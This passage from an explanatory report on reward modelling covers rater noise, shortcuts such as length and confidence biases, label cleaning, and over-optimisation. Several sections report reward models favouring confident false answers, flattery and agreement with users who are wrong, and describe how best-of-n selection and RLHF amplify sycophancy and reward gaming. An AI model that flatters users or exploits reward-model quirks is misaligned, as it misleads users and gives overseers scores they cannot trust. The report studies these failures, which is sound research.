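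If asked again, raters in this pool would repeat their choice 70% of the time on average, compared with 58% in the pool whose raters make mistakes and 100% in the pool with two settled groups. Repeated ratings can therefore help tell these pools apart, but preference datasets rarely include them.

In PluriHarms, people rate the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of prompts in it that asked for the same thing in different words. When the same person rated both prompts in a pair, in 17% of cases the two ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to push a nuclear reactor past its safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

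Removing the least consistent raters flipped the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts, so choosing whose votes count as noise can matter as much as choosing how to combine them. This result also weakens the case for treating every contested pair in *Diverging Preferences* as a disagreement between considered views, since a plausible reason to disagree about length doesn't show that a rater would make the same choice next week.

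However, the 18.6% doesn't show that the filtered labels were better, because removing raters at random would also flip some close votes. The less consistent raters were more lenient on average, and some of them may have been lenient after careful thought, in which case the filter removed a minority judgment along with the noise. Raters who score nearly everything close to 100 also have little room to be inconsistent, so strict raters could look more reliable than they are. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

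Consistency checks also miss differences in how raters interpret the instructions. One rater may always read "helpful" as "informative" and another as "emotionally supportive". Both would be consistent, and their disagreement would look like a difference in values, even though clearer instructions might remove it.

### What it takes to keep disagreement visible

The easiest remedy needs extra AI judgments but no new ratings from people. For each training pair, Padmakumar and colleagues asked an AI model ten times which of the two replies was better, then changed the loss so that the reward model had to produce a larger gap between their scores when the ten answers agreed. The reward model's correlation with estimated public preference rose from 0.57 to 0.63 on prompts with several right answers and hardly changed on the others. But variation among one model's answers is a doubtful substitute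 for variation among people, and Padmakumar and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence for using it this way is mixed.

Variance-aware reward models predict a spread as well as an average, which requires more information than comparisons provide. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) show that doubling every mean and every standard deviation leaves all the predicted votes unchanged, so the size of a spread has no fixed meaning. They address this by labeling individual replies against two fixed standards, one low and one high.

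Suppose a reply has an 84% chance of clearing the low bar, set at 0, and a 50% chance of clearing the high bar, set at 1. Only a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 fit both figures. Another reply, with chances of 69% and 50%, has the same mean but a standard deviation of 2, so it is just as good on average and more divisive.

The extra labels came from an existing reward model or an AI judge, and half of them kept most of the benefit. One version trained on MultiPref scored 80.4% on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, compared with 71.7% for the Bradley-Terry model, but it was slightly worse at predicting votes from Chatbot Arena (58.2% against 59.3%). Some of the improvement on RewardBench may come from knowledge carried over from the AI judge. An AI judge's labels also reveal little about how people differ, so a developer who wants to measure human disagreement would have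 to pay people to apply the two standards. Even then, a spread doesn't show who disagrees or why, and it can't reveal a rare exception on which all the raters agree.

Jury learning, a method from 2022, keeps track of who disagrees. It predicts how each rater would judge a reply, and the developer must decide which groups to represent, and in what proportions, when combining the predictions. For example, a developer could give pharmacists a third of the jury seats on questions about medicines. The method requires records of each rater's relevant characteristics and enough ratings from each person to learn from. Muhumuza and colleagues could not try it on HateXplain because the dataset has no demographic information.

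Some methods weight groups of raters during training. MaxMin-RLHF, for example, estimates a separate reward function for each group and trains the policy to do as well as possible for the group it serves worst. These methods require knowing or inferring each rater's group, and small groups may supply too few ratings to estimate a reliable reward function.

A rule that protects the worst-served group doesn't always favour the minority with more at stake. In the college example, essay advice is worth at least 5 points to both groups, while the grant reply is worth only 4 to well-off students. The rule would therefore choose essay advice, even though the grant reply is worth 25 points more to low-income students.

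Comparing groups is also difficult because random mistakes shrink Bradley-Terry gaps, so a careless group looks as though it cares less.

Personal reward models go furthest, by predicting what each user wants. Gârbacea describes systems that learn a numerical profile of each user, train a small set of extra parameters per user, or put the user's stated preferences and past conversations into the prompt. The last option needs no retraining, but it takes up space in the prompt and may change a reply's style more than its reasoning. All of these methods need information from each user, which new users haven't yet supplied and others may not want to share. Gârbacea reports gains of 15% to 30% over non-personalised models on one benchmark, but acknowledges that personalisation could trap users in filter bubbles or make them easier to manipulate. The proposed safeguard is to let preferences vary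 only within safety limits that apply to everyone.

A personal model could give reply B to people who want help at once and reply C to people who would rather hear from a pharmacist. But it should not tell a user with a kidney condition that ibuprofen is safe just because that user likes reassuring answers. It also cannot determine the safety limits that apply to everyone. Someone has to choose those, and if raters are to have authority over that choice, the developer needs a representative group of them and a fair way to count their votes.

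## How rare and context-dependent judgments drop out

A minority judgment disappears because other raters outvote it, but a reward model can also lose a judgment that nearly every rater would share. Suppose the developer gives all the raters a leaflet on painkillers, so that most of them now prefer reply B, which warns the user with the kidney condition against ibuprofen. The trained model may still score reply A higher.

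A reward model can lose rare or context-dependent judgments in four ways. The training data may contain too few examples of a judgment to affect the model. A simpler rule, such as preferring the longer reply, may predict the ratings almost as well as the rater's real reason does. The rater's choice may depend on a fact that is missing from the text the model receives. Or the rater may have a reason that a choice between two replies can't express.

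### One exception in a hundred comparisons

Suppose 1% of comparisons are exceptions, in which the usual reason for preferring a reply doesn't hold. A reward model picks the right reply in 85% of ordinary cases and 10% of exceptions. A rater is right 80% of the time on both. Out of 10,000 comparisons, each gets this many right:

| | Ordinary cases (9,900) | Exceptions (100) | All (10,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
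| Reward model | 8,415 | 10 | 8,425 (84.25%) |
| Rater | 7,920 | 80 | 8,000 (80%) |

The model is over four percentage points more accurate than the rater, even though it gets nearly every exception wrong. It judges 495 more ordinary cases correctly than the rater does, but 70 fewer exceptions. This is another example of the broken-leg problem.

If the model handled exceptions as well as the rater does, its accuracy would rise only to 84.95%. On a test set of 1,000 comparisons the standard error is about 1.2 points, so a developer could not see the difference. A developer who cared only about overall accuracy would also have little reason to look for it. Stiennon and colleagues found that doubling the training data raised their reward model's accuracy by about 1.1 points, and doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8.

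The rater would make fewer mistakes than the model only if exceptions made up more than one comparison in 15. But that threshold applies only if all mistakes are equally bad. If a mistake on an exception does more than about seven times as much harm as an ordinary one, the rater does less harm overall. Advice that damages someone's kidneys could easily be more than seven times as harmful as a clumsy paragraph.

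With only one rating per pair, the model has to judge these exceptions by relying on other cases, most of which follow the usual rule. Voting doesn't cause the problem, since the majority of eleven raters who independently judged one of these exceptions would be right 99% of the time.

### Too few examples to learn from

Suppose the model trains on those 10,000 comparisons, with one rating each, and a single rule gives the right answer in every ordinary case. The raters' random mistakes produce 1,980 ratings that go against the rule, and the exceptions add 80 correct ones. So 96% of the ratings that break the rule are mistakes, and a model that treats them all as noise will nearly always be right. The averaging that makes the model better than a rater on ordinary cases also removes the raters' correct judgments about the exceptions.

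Whether the model can learn from the 80 correct ratings depends on how much the exceptions have in common. If all 100 involve a kidney condition, they share a feature the model can recognise. Learning that feature would cut the average loss on those cases from 1.31 to 0.50 and the loss on the whole dataset by 1.6%, which is enough for the model to pick it up in training. But the 100 exceptions may all be different. For example, one user may take a medicine that reacts with grapefruit, while another has just been bereaved and doesn't want a cheerful reply. Each kind of exception then appears only once, and the model can't distinguish a single rating that correctly breaks the rule from a careless click.

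In *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2020), Vitaly Feldman studied data that contains many rare kinds of case. In a training set of 10,000 examples, a kind that makes up one in 10,000 cases has a 37% chance of appearing exactly once. Together, such kinds can account for a large share of the cases a model later handles. Feldman proved that on such data, a learning method can come close to the best possible accuracy only if it memorises the labels of examples that are the only one of their kind. It also has to memorise some useless labels, because nothing in the data distinguishes an example of a rare kind from an outlier or a mislabelled case.

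Memorising is less risky than the 96% figure suggests, because thousands of similar cases counteract a wrong label on an ordinary case. Still, developers of reward models usually try to avoid it. Bai and colleagues typically trained for a single pass through the data, which leaves little opportunity to memorise. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found that training for more than one pass can help, contrary to accepted practice. This may be because extra passes help the model handle rare cases, though they could also help in other ways.

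Rare cases can also suffer when a developer shrinks a model to save computation. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019), Sara Hooker and colleagues removed a large share of the connections from trained image classifiers. Overall accuracy hardly changed, but it fell disproportionately on a small set of images, many of them unusual or hard to label. In a follow-up on photographs of celebrities, errors grew most for groups with few examples in the data. Results from image classifiers are only suggestive for reward models, but they show that a model's average accuracy can hold steady while it gets much worse on unusual cases.

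### Shortcuts that usually give the right answer

A model can miss exceptions even when it has plenty of examples, if a simpler rule already predicts most of the ratings. Length was the main such rule in early reward models. Stiennon and colleagues had people edit summaries to improve them, then asked other people, who didn't know which version was the edited one, to choose between the two. They also scored both versions with their 6.7-billion-parameter reward model. The figures show how often each preferred the edited version:

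| Effect of the edit | Reward model | People |
|---|---|---|
| Made the summary longer | 89.2% | 88.6% |
| Made the summary shorter | 66.0% | 76.2% |
| All edits | 83.7% | 85.6% |

(For shortening edits, the main text of the paper gives slightly different figures, 62.6% and 76.4%.)

The averages imply that only about a quarter of the edits shortened the summary, so the model and people differed by just two points overall despite differing by ten on those edits. People also preferred the shortened versions less often than the lengthened ones, either because the cuts were smaller improvements or because people also favor longer text. But the model penalized good cuts far more than people did. Its result on lengthening edits is also less impressive than it looks, because a bonus for length would have favored the improved version whether or not the model detected the improvement.

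Bai and colleagues found a different shortcut in the mistakes of their preference model, which scored 86% where people had averaged 75%. In its three most confident mistakes, the better reply admitted to not knowing the answer, while the worse reply was thorough and well written but contained misleading information.

In the most extreme case, a question about how US presidential elections work, the model strongly preferred a false answer to a better reply that apologised for not knowing and suggested a Google search. The false answer claimed to have looked the information up on a government website, and said that there are 270 electors and that a candidate needs at least 250 of their votes. There are actually 538 electors, and a candidate needs 270 votes.

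An informative reply is usually better than an admission of ignorance, so a model that learned to prefer informative replies would be right most of the time. The raters may have strengthened this preference through their own mistakes. The researchers told them that lying isn't helpful but didn't expect them to check many facts, and the raters often preferred replies with web addresses that didn't work. The election answer was also unlike anything in the training data, since the researchers wrote it themselves and the model had trained only on text from AI systems. Three examples aren't enough to tell these explanations apart. It is also unclear whether people did better on these three questions, because the 75% is an average over the whole test.

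### Biases in newer reward models

Reward models still prefer confident answers. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models, including the one that led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time. They added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the start of some replies to questions with known answers. Adding the phrase to the correct answer lowered the models' accuracy by 22.6% on average. When both answers were wrong, all five models preferred the one without the phrase, although the hedged answer is more honest.

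The length bias has reversed in several newer reward models. Fein and colleagues tested models on school maths problems, comparing a wrong answer with two correct ones, one of normal length (171 words on average) and one padded to 477 words. The oldest model, based on a network called DeBERTa, could hardly tell right from wrong at normal length but often chose the correct answer once it was padded. Several newer models sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one. Their developers had selected the training data to remove the preference for length and apparently overcorrected.

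Each reward model also gave somewhat higher or lower scores to text that resembled the writing of particular language models. The correlations averaged only about 0.1, but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some language models. A policy could therefore raise its score a little by imitating a style the reward model favors.

A weak pattern in the ratings can become a firm preference in the reward model. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya et al., 2025) examined 2,500 comparisons from a dataset used to train several popular reward models. When only one of the two replies contained jargon, raters chose it 54.4% of the time, and when only one was formatted as a list, they chose it 65.5% of the time.

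A language model then rewrote replies so that the two versions differed mainly in one feature: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. Three people judged each pair. Across the five features, the preferences of the reward models and AI judges conflicted with the human majority 39.4% of the time. The reward models' conflict rate was above 50% for jargon and vagueness but only about 15% for lists, which people also liked. AI judges chose the flattering version about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

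Some of this happens because a reward model turns a slight majority preference into a consistent choice when nothing else separates the replies. If raters prefer the reply with jargon 54.4% of the time in the training data, the model learns a score gap of only 0.18, which other differences between the replies would usually outweigh. But when the replies are otherwise equal, the one with jargon scores higher every time. Counting how often a model chooses the biased reply therefore exaggerates the strength of the bias. This doesn't explain the model's disagreement with people, though, since people tended, if anything, to dislike the added features on these matched pairs.

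### What happens when developers remove a shortcut

Making the score independent of length would keep the reward model from using length as a shortcut, but people sometimes care how long an answer is. Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* that someone who asks for a simple explanation of a difficult subject often wants a long answer, while someone who asks what makes garlic spicy wants a short one.

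In one experiment, researchers trained reward models on human comparisons of answers to questions, then divided the test pairs into length-sensitive and length-neutral ones, according to how the lengths of the chosen and rejected answers compared. An ordinary reward model failed on 19% of the length-sensitive pairs and 64% of the length-neutral ones. Two standard methods of removing length bias cut failures on the length-neutral pairs to 37–39%, but raised failures on the length-sensitive pairs to 44–45%. Overall accuracy fell from 62% to 59% with one method and 58% with the other.

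Their own method gives the model three outputs. One scores quality apart from length, one scores length, and one reads only the prompt and decides how much length should count:

score = quality + (weight chosen from the prompt) × length score

This version failed on 30% of the length-sensitive pairs and 47% of the length-neutral ones. Its overall accuracy was 63%, only one point better than the ordinary model's. The trade-off arises partly because the test pairs were divided by the lengths of the answers that raters chose and rejected, not by what the question called for. A method that reduces the preference for long answers will therefore tend to do better on one group and worse on the other. The method can also learn only differences between prompts that show up in many ratings, so it could learn that requests for explanations deserve longer answers, but not that one unusual request does.

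Fein and colleagues tried removing a bias from a finished model by editing its internal activations, the numbers it computes just before the score. They recorded these activations for hedged and unhedged versions of the same answers. The difference between the two averages gives a direction that represents hedging, and subtracting each activation's component along that direction stops the score from depending on it. This method reduced the length and hedging biases, while average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed between 69% and 70%. The stable accuracy is reassuring, but it also shows that the models' treatment of honest uncertainty can change substantially with little effect on a leading benchmark.

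The same technique failed for agreement with the user. A reward model should favour agreement only when the user is right. Removing the direction that represented agreement couldn't reduce agreement when the user was wrong without also reducing it when the user was right, or causing some other problem.

Removing one shortcut can also strengthen another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model against a strong reward model and subtracted a penalty from the reward for every hundred tokens (word fragments) in the reply. Replies became shorter, as intended, but also overconfident. The model answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly, although its multiple-choice score didn't change. Without the penalty, neither its confidence nor its accuracy shifted, so the penalty was responsible.

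Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed only on a fixed set of test replies can distinguish a successful correction from one that has moved the bias elsewhere, even if the tester knows the true value of every reply. The policy will write replies outside the test set, and the correction may fail on them. Lamparth and colleagues also reviewed 30 published works on correcting biases and found that none reported enough evidence to rule out that the bias had moved.

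### Facts that are missing from the input

In other cases, the information that should decide the judgment isn't in the text. Bai and colleagues' raters often preferred replies with web addresses that didn't work. Suppose one rater had clicked every link and rejected the replies with broken ones. Those choices would have been well founded, but the reward model received only the text of the address, which may look the same whether or not the page exists. In the training data, the rater would seem to prefer replies with links in some cases and reject them in others, for no apparent reason.

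A reward model that can't open links can't tell which ones work, and more ratings won't help. If 95% of plausible-looking links work, the model will favour the reply with a link, even when that link is dead.

A rater's purpose can be missing in the same way. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2025) note in *RMB* that people want concision in a summary but not necessarily in creative writing. They argue that a request about violent crime calls for a firm refusal, while one about self-harm also calls for compassion. The prompt shows these differences. But when a user asks for comments on an essay, the right reply may depend on whether the essay is due tomorrow or the user is a child, and the prompt may mention neither.

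In *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (2024), Silviu Pitis and colleagues split the judgment into two steps, first choosing the context and then deciding which reply is better in that context. To test the second step, they built pairs of comparisons in which the prompt and the two replies stay the same but a different stated context reverses the winner. A model that ignores the context gives the same verdict both times, so it gets exactly half of the comparisons right. Existing reward models did better when the researchers supplied the context, but didn't make full use of it. A model trained on these comparisons outperformed GPT-4 on the datasets the researchers tested.

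This is good evidence that reward models can learn to reverse a verdict when given the deciding fact. But someone still has to notice that the user's age or deadline matters and write it down, and most preference datasets are collected without asking raters to do this.

### Reasons that a comparison can't record

A rater may have a sound objection, based on facts in the text, that their choice between two replies can't convey. Suppose both replies to the user with the kidney condition recommend ibuprofen. A rater who thinks both are dangerous still has to pick one, and picks the one that is more clearly written. The reward model learns from this choice to favor clarity, but not to penalize recommending ibuprofen to someone with a kidney condition. Training uses only the difference between the two replies' scores, so an objection that applies equally to both has no effect.

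A choice also doesn't show how much the rater cares, as with the students who needed the Pell Grant. Bai and colleagues let raters indicate how strong a preference was, but used this only to discard the weakest preferences, and weighted the rest equally in training.

Even a clear choice can have several explanations. If reply B warns against ibuprofen and is also shorter, the rater may have chosen it for the warning or for its brevity. The model can learn which feature matters from enough varied comparisons, but with only a few, it will tend to attribute the choice to whichever feature explains more of the other ratings. Exceptions are rare by definition, so the model is most likely to learn the wrong reason for a correct choice in those cases.

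Stiennon and colleagues suggested having raters edit replies or explain their preferences. An edit that deleted only a reply's ibuprofen recommendation would show exactly what was wrong with the reply, whereas a vote against it would not. But edits and explanations take longer than a click, so a developer would get fewer of them for the same money and might collect no examples of the rarest cases.

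### What current benchmarks show

Benchmarks that report results by task type give some idea of where the losses are. RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts in six domains. In most domains, a model must pick the one good reply out of four, so guessing would score 25%. One domain tests precise instructions, such as answering without the letter "u". Only one of the four replies follows the instruction, and Malik and colleagues checked that following it had not made the reply worse in other ways. A model that judges only general quality therefore has little basis for picking the right reply.

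The leading models did much worse on this task than on any other. The best, Skywork-Reward-V2, scored 66%, compared with 98% at spotting off-topic replies and 97% on safety. The other top models scored between 35% and 62%. Some of the shortfall may arise because language models process text as word fragments and have trouble with individual letters. A model may have more difficulty detecting the letter "u" than giving it the right weight in its score.

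How a benchmark averages its results can also hide a weak domain. Only 160 of the prompts in RewardBench 2 test precise instructions. Skywork-Reward-V2 averages 85% if each of the five multiple-choice domains counts equally, which is close to how the benchmark calculates its total. It would average 89% if each prompt counted equally.

Newer AI judges score more evenly across domains but still do worse in some. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) reports results for Qwen3.6-35B, an open-weight model, judging replies with rubrics it wrote itself. The model scored 90% on the original RewardBench. On the same five domains of RewardBench 2, it averaged 76%, and its lowest domain score was 68%.

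RMB covers 49 kinds of situation, 37 for helpfulness and 12 for harmlessness. The models it tested date from 2024, but the results show how much the choice of situation can matter. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best at choosing the more helpful of two replies, at 84%, but it scored 76% on harmlessness, behind several others. When it had to rank the best reply above each of several worse ones, it scored 71% on helpfulness and 52% on harmlessness.

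RMB's main limitation as a test of how reward models handle exceptions is that GPT-4 supplied the correct answers. For each prompt, GPT-4 listed five features that a good reply should have, then scored the replies against them. Human annotators agreed with the resulting preferences 75% of the time on helpfulness and 78% on harmlessness. If GPT-4 overlooked the fact that should have decided a case, a reward model that noticed it would be marked wrong.

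Most preference data is in English, so other languages are also rare cases. RMB uses only English prompts. M-RewardBench, which Gureja and colleagues released in 2024, tests reward models on translated comparisons in 23 languages. The models were less accurate in other languages than in English, particularly in languages with less training text, and sometimes ranked the same two replies differently when the language changed. Because the comparisons are translations, they leave out judgments that arise only in another language, such as whether a Japanese reply uses the right level of politeness.

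Evidence about specialist fields is mixed. For the vagueness test, Bharadwaj and colleagues mostly used questions about research on language processing, where a good answer has to be specific. The reward models conflicted with people on more than half of the pairs. But in *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) report that a model trained only on votes from the mathematics section of Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, predicted 62.9% of ordinary chatbot users' votes, and that a model trained on the whole network did no better, at 62.8%. This suggests that many preferences carry over from one field to another. Because those are preferences that different fields share, the result reveals little about the judgments that only a pharmacist or a tax lawyer would make.

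### Do larger models already know the exceptions?

One objection is that a reward model doesn't learn everything from ratings. If it is built from a large language model, its earlier training already included many texts about ibuprofen and kidneys. It may need the ratings only to learn that raters care about safety, and could then recognise thousands of exceptions that no rater met.

There is evidence that reward models lose rare and context-dependent judgments. Stiennon and colleagues took good summaries of posts from r/tifu, a forum where people share embarrassing stories, and added "What should I do?" to the end, which would suit a request for advice but not these posts. Their 1.3-billion-parameter reward model scored the original summary higher only 34% of the time, while the 6.7-billion-parameter model did so 75% of the time. Bai and colleagues found that larger preference models performed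 much better than smaller ones when either helpfulness or harmlessness data was scarce. A model trained mainly on one kind of data did worse than chance on the other.

Wang and colleagues trained models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on up to 15 million pairs of answers from Stack Exchange, using votes as the ratings. With more parameters and more training data, the models got steadily better at spotting replies that were well written but wrong, incomplete or off-topic. Bai's election answer was one such reply. On questions of fact, mathematics and programming, the larger models improved on more of the tests than the smaller ones.

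Making a reward model larger doesn't remove every shortcut. When Stiennon and colleagues had models compare a post's title with the same title written twice, the smaller model preferred the single title 85% of the time and the larger one only 58%. In Wang and colleagues' tests of subjective preference, larger models didn't consistently do better. Wang and colleagues suggest that their models had become less sensitive to style, while the people or AI judges behind some of those tests still favoured longer or richer replies. If so, the lack of improvement is partly due to the judges' own use of style as a shortcut.

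A reward model can also fail to apply knowledge it has. Fein and colleagues selected questions for which each model scored the correct answer highest, then added a wrong suggestion from the user to the prompt. With the suggestion added, the models favored answers that agreed with the user between 24% and 63% of the time. Lack of knowledge can't explain this, because each model had ranked the answers correctly without it.

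Larger size seemed to help here too. Of two Skywork models trained in the same way, the 0.6-billion-parameter model agreed with the wrong suggestion 43% of the time and the 8-billion-parameter model 24% of the time. But training mattered at least as much. Two other models, both built on the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, agreed with the user 31% and 58% of the time.

Pretraining makes a reward model more likely to recognise the danger in reply A, but the ratings still determine how much that danger counts against a fluent, confident answer. Burns and colleagues' experiments are consistent with this, since weak labels drew out less of a strong model's ability on reward modelling than on any other task. And if the user never mentions the kidney condition, a rater who happens to know about it has information that pretraining cannot supply.

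## How data filtering and policy training enlarge the loss

When a reward model fails to learn a judgment, the ratings that express it are usually still in the dataset, so a better model might learn it later. Developers' next steps often make that less likely. They use existing models to clean the ratings, which can remove all the ratings that express the judgment. They train a policy on the reward model's scores, which can turn a small scoring error into a consistent pattern of behavior. Many also take new labels from AI judges instead of human raters, which leaves fewer opportunities to recover the judgment from new data.

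### Overruling the raters

Preference data can be cleaned by checking each human label against reward models from elsewhere. Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, applied eight leading reward models to Bai and colleagues' helpfulness and harmlessness data. None of the eight agreed with the rater on 7% of the comparisons, and only one to three did on another 19%. In one comparison where none agreed, a user had asked what to buy a dog for Christmas. The rater chose a reply that suggested asking the dog, while all eight models preferred one that suggested a bed and some toys. The rater may have clicked the wrong button or liked the joke.

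Three people then judged 40 comparisons from each of four levels of agreement and explained their choices. Where all eight models and most of the new judges disagreed with the original rater, Yeh and colleagues attributed 64% of the disagreements to plain mistakes. The rest involved subjective questions, different standards or two bad replies. Their cleaning method nevertheless flips every label that all eight models reject. It also deletes the harmlessness comparisons on which only one to three models agreed with the rater, because many of these offered two bad replies. It keeps everything else, partly to preserve differences of opinion. By their figures, the method flips about 7% of the dataset and deletes about 8%.

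This kind of filter can remove the correct ratings on exceptions. In the earlier example of 10,000 comparisons, a simple rule failed only on 100 exceptions, and raters were right 80% of the time. Suppose the filtering model has learned the rule, and the developer deletes every rating that contradicts it. A spot check would show that 96% of the deleted ratings were mistaken, but the filter would also have deleted all 80 correct ratings on exceptions. The 20 mistaken ratings on exceptions agree with the rule, so they would be the only ones left. If the developer flipped the labels instead of deleting the ratings, all 100 ratings on exceptions would favour the wrong reply.

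Cleaning the test set in the same way hides the damage:

| | Original test labels | Cleaned test labels |
|---|---|---|
| Model that always follows the rule | 79.4% | 100% |
| Model that is right in every case | 80.0% | 99.7% |

On the cleaned labels, the worse model comes out ahead.

This matters for one of Yeh and colleagues' results. A model trained on the original data predicted 72% of the labels in its test set, and a model trained on the cleaned data predicted 83% of the labels in its own test set. Much of that gain could come from the change of test set. For example, a model that matched 72 of 100 original labels would score about 82% if cleaning flipped seven labels it had disagreed with and removed eight contested ones, half of which it had matched. This assumes that the model had matched the committee's label on all seven, so the test set's true contribution may be smaller.

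GPT-4o also compared the two models' answers to 100 prompts, and the model trained on cleaned data won or tied 77% of the time. This is better evidence of a real improvement because it doesn't depend on the cleaned labels. But if GPT-4o and the committee overlook the same exceptions, this comparison won't reveal that either.

### How well cleaning works

Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, compared 13 cleaning methods on four datasets. They trained an 8-billion-parameter language model on each version of the data with DPO, then scored its answers with a reward model that had played no part in the cleaning. The most successful method polled six reward models and deleted the comparisons on which most of them rejected the label. It earned the highest average score of all the methods on every dataset. Flipping the same labels gave very different results:

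| Dataset | No cleaning | Labels deleted | Labels flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (Bai and colleagues) | 6.00 | 7.29 | 7.01 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 4.25 | 4.03 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 8.48 | 3.18 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 6.83 | 5.46 |

Flipping the labels that the committee rejected gave worse results than no cleaning on three of the four datasets. If the committee had been right about nearly every label it rejected, flipping should have helped too. Yeh and Li read 50 of the rejected HelpSteer2 comparisons and found that some of the rejected labels were correct. They also found many poor prompts, such as bare greetings or requests to describe products with no information about them, where the model would have learned little from either label.

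So part of the benefit probably comes from removing bad prompts rather than bad judgments. One method ignored the labels and kept the prompts that covered the most topics and tasks. Consistent with this explanation, it did slightly better than the committee on two datasets in an AI judge's comparisons, though its average reward was lower. Yeh and Li acknowledge that, without known right answers, they can't measure how many sound labels each method discards.

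SelectiveRM, a method from Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, discards ratings during training. It matches the ratings in the data with the reward model's own predictions, at a cost that depends on how far apart the two texts and their scores are:

cost = (distance between the texts' representations)² + penalty for the gap between rating and prediction

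The developer chooses what share of the ratings to match, such as 80%, and the algorithm finds the easiest way to match that share. The remaining ratings have no effect on that training step. A rating is hard to match when the model predicts something different for similar texts. Suppose a rater gives a low score to a reply that recommends ibuprofen to someone with a kidney condition, and the dataset has hundreds of similar replies to people without one. Unless the model's representation clearly separates the kidney cases, the correct rating will be among the first the algorithm drops.

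Pan and colleagues tested SelectiveRM on labels they had left unaltered, which avoids the problem of a cleaned test set. The method lowered the average squared error by about a quarter on HelpSteer (0.083 to 0.063) and by more than a third on PKU-SafeRLHF (0.089 to 0.057). However, they had created the errors in the training data by flipping labels, so the ratings they wanted the method to discard were wrong by design. They acknowledge that it relies on correct labels being more consistent with similar cases than wrong ones, and warn about errors that follow a pattern. A correct label that differs from those of similar cases also violates this assumption.

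They also ran a standard tool for finding label errors on five datasets. It flagged 1% to 6% of the labels in three of them, which they used for their experiments. They left out the other two, the Anthropic data and SHP, which also has human labels, after the tool flagged 39% and 48% of them. Random labels would be wrong half the time, so either the choices in SHP are close to random or, more plausibly, the tool counts many real preferences as errors. Pan and colleagues recommend discarding roughly the estimated share of errors, which for SHP would mean almost half the ratings.

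### When filtering doesn't help

Stiennon and colleagues had less success with filtering in 2020, reporting that their attempts "generally hurt reward model accuracy". The model learned less from low-confidence labels than from confident ones, but removing the low-confidence labels was worse than keeping them. Excluding raters with poorer agreement rates didn't help either.

These findings don't necessarily conflict with the later gains. A label that is right 60% of the time still pushes the scores in the right direction on average, so deleting it loses information. The summarisation raters also received training and regular feedback, whereas Anthropic's crowdworkers had little guidance, so the summarisation data probably needed less cleaning. Stiennon and colleagues measured success by how accurately a reward model predicted human choices, while the cleaning studies mostly relied on AI judges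 and other reward models.

Filters that look for unreliable annotators have a similar problem. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) tested three methods of detecting spam among crowdworkers. Most spammers' labels had much the same distribution as good workers' labels, so methods that look for unusual behaviour can miss the spammers and remove people with minority opinions. Contested cases can disappear from benchmarks too. *Omni-Reward* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, removed 15% of its samples because the annotators could not reach a consensus, so a model can't lose points on it for mishandling such cases.

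Some methods try to remove noise without removing dissent. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, 2025) uses information about raters' backgrounds to separate careless labels from disagreements between groups. In tests on synthetic data, it recovered the true labels better than ordinary ways of combining votes. Like jury learning, it depends on records of who the raters are.

*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) reverses the usual filter. To train a reward model for a cultural minority, it keeps only the group's labels that a general reward model disagrees with, which make up a third to a half of the data. This makes sense if the developer wants to correct the general model's errors, but it also concentrates the raters' mistakes. Suppose the group's preferences differ from the general model's on 20% of pairs, and its raters make mistakes 20% of the time. The filter then keeps 32%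 of the labels, and half of those are mistakes.

### Searching for replies that score too high

A reward model's average accuracy matters less once a developer uses it to choose among many replies. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example in which a language model answers a prompt with a good reply 49% of the time, a mediocre one 49% of the time and a bad one 2% of the time. Their true values are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward model ranks the good reply above the mediocre one but scores the bad reply highest because of a superficial feature. The bad reply could be a fluent, confident recommendation of ibuprofen to the user with the kidney condition.

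If two replies drawn at random are of different kinds, this reward model picks the better one 92% of the time. But best-of-n selection, which returns the highest-scoring of n replies, gives these results:

| Number of replies (n) | Chance of returning the bad reply | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.74 |
| 4 | 8% | 0.84 |
| 16 | 28% | 0.76 |
| 100 | 87% | 0.47 |

Selecting from four replies mostly removes mediocre answers, but when there are 100, the rare error determines the result nearly every time, and the outcome is much worse than with no selection.

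*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes the same effect for sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. When a reply scores higher than a fraction u of the alternatives, best-of-n selection multiplies its probability by about n × uⁿ⁻¹. When n is 16, a reply at the 99th percentile becomes about 14 times as likely, while a median reply becomes about 2,000 times less likely. Any behaviour over-represented among the highest-scoring replies therefore becomes more common, even if it is rare overall and the reward model usually gives it low scores.

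Reinforcement learning shifts the policy towards high-scoring replies more gradually than best-of-n does. It can also shift the policy further, because each update starts from a policy that has already changed.

### Early measurements, 2020 to 2022

Stiennon and colleagues measured how optimising against a reward model affects summary quality. They trained summarisation policies with penalties of different strengths for departing from the starting model, and raters compared the policies' summaries with human-written ones. Light optimisation produced better summaries. As optimisation increased, the reward model predicted further improvement, but raters liked the summaries less, and eventually the model's scores became anti-correlated with human preference.

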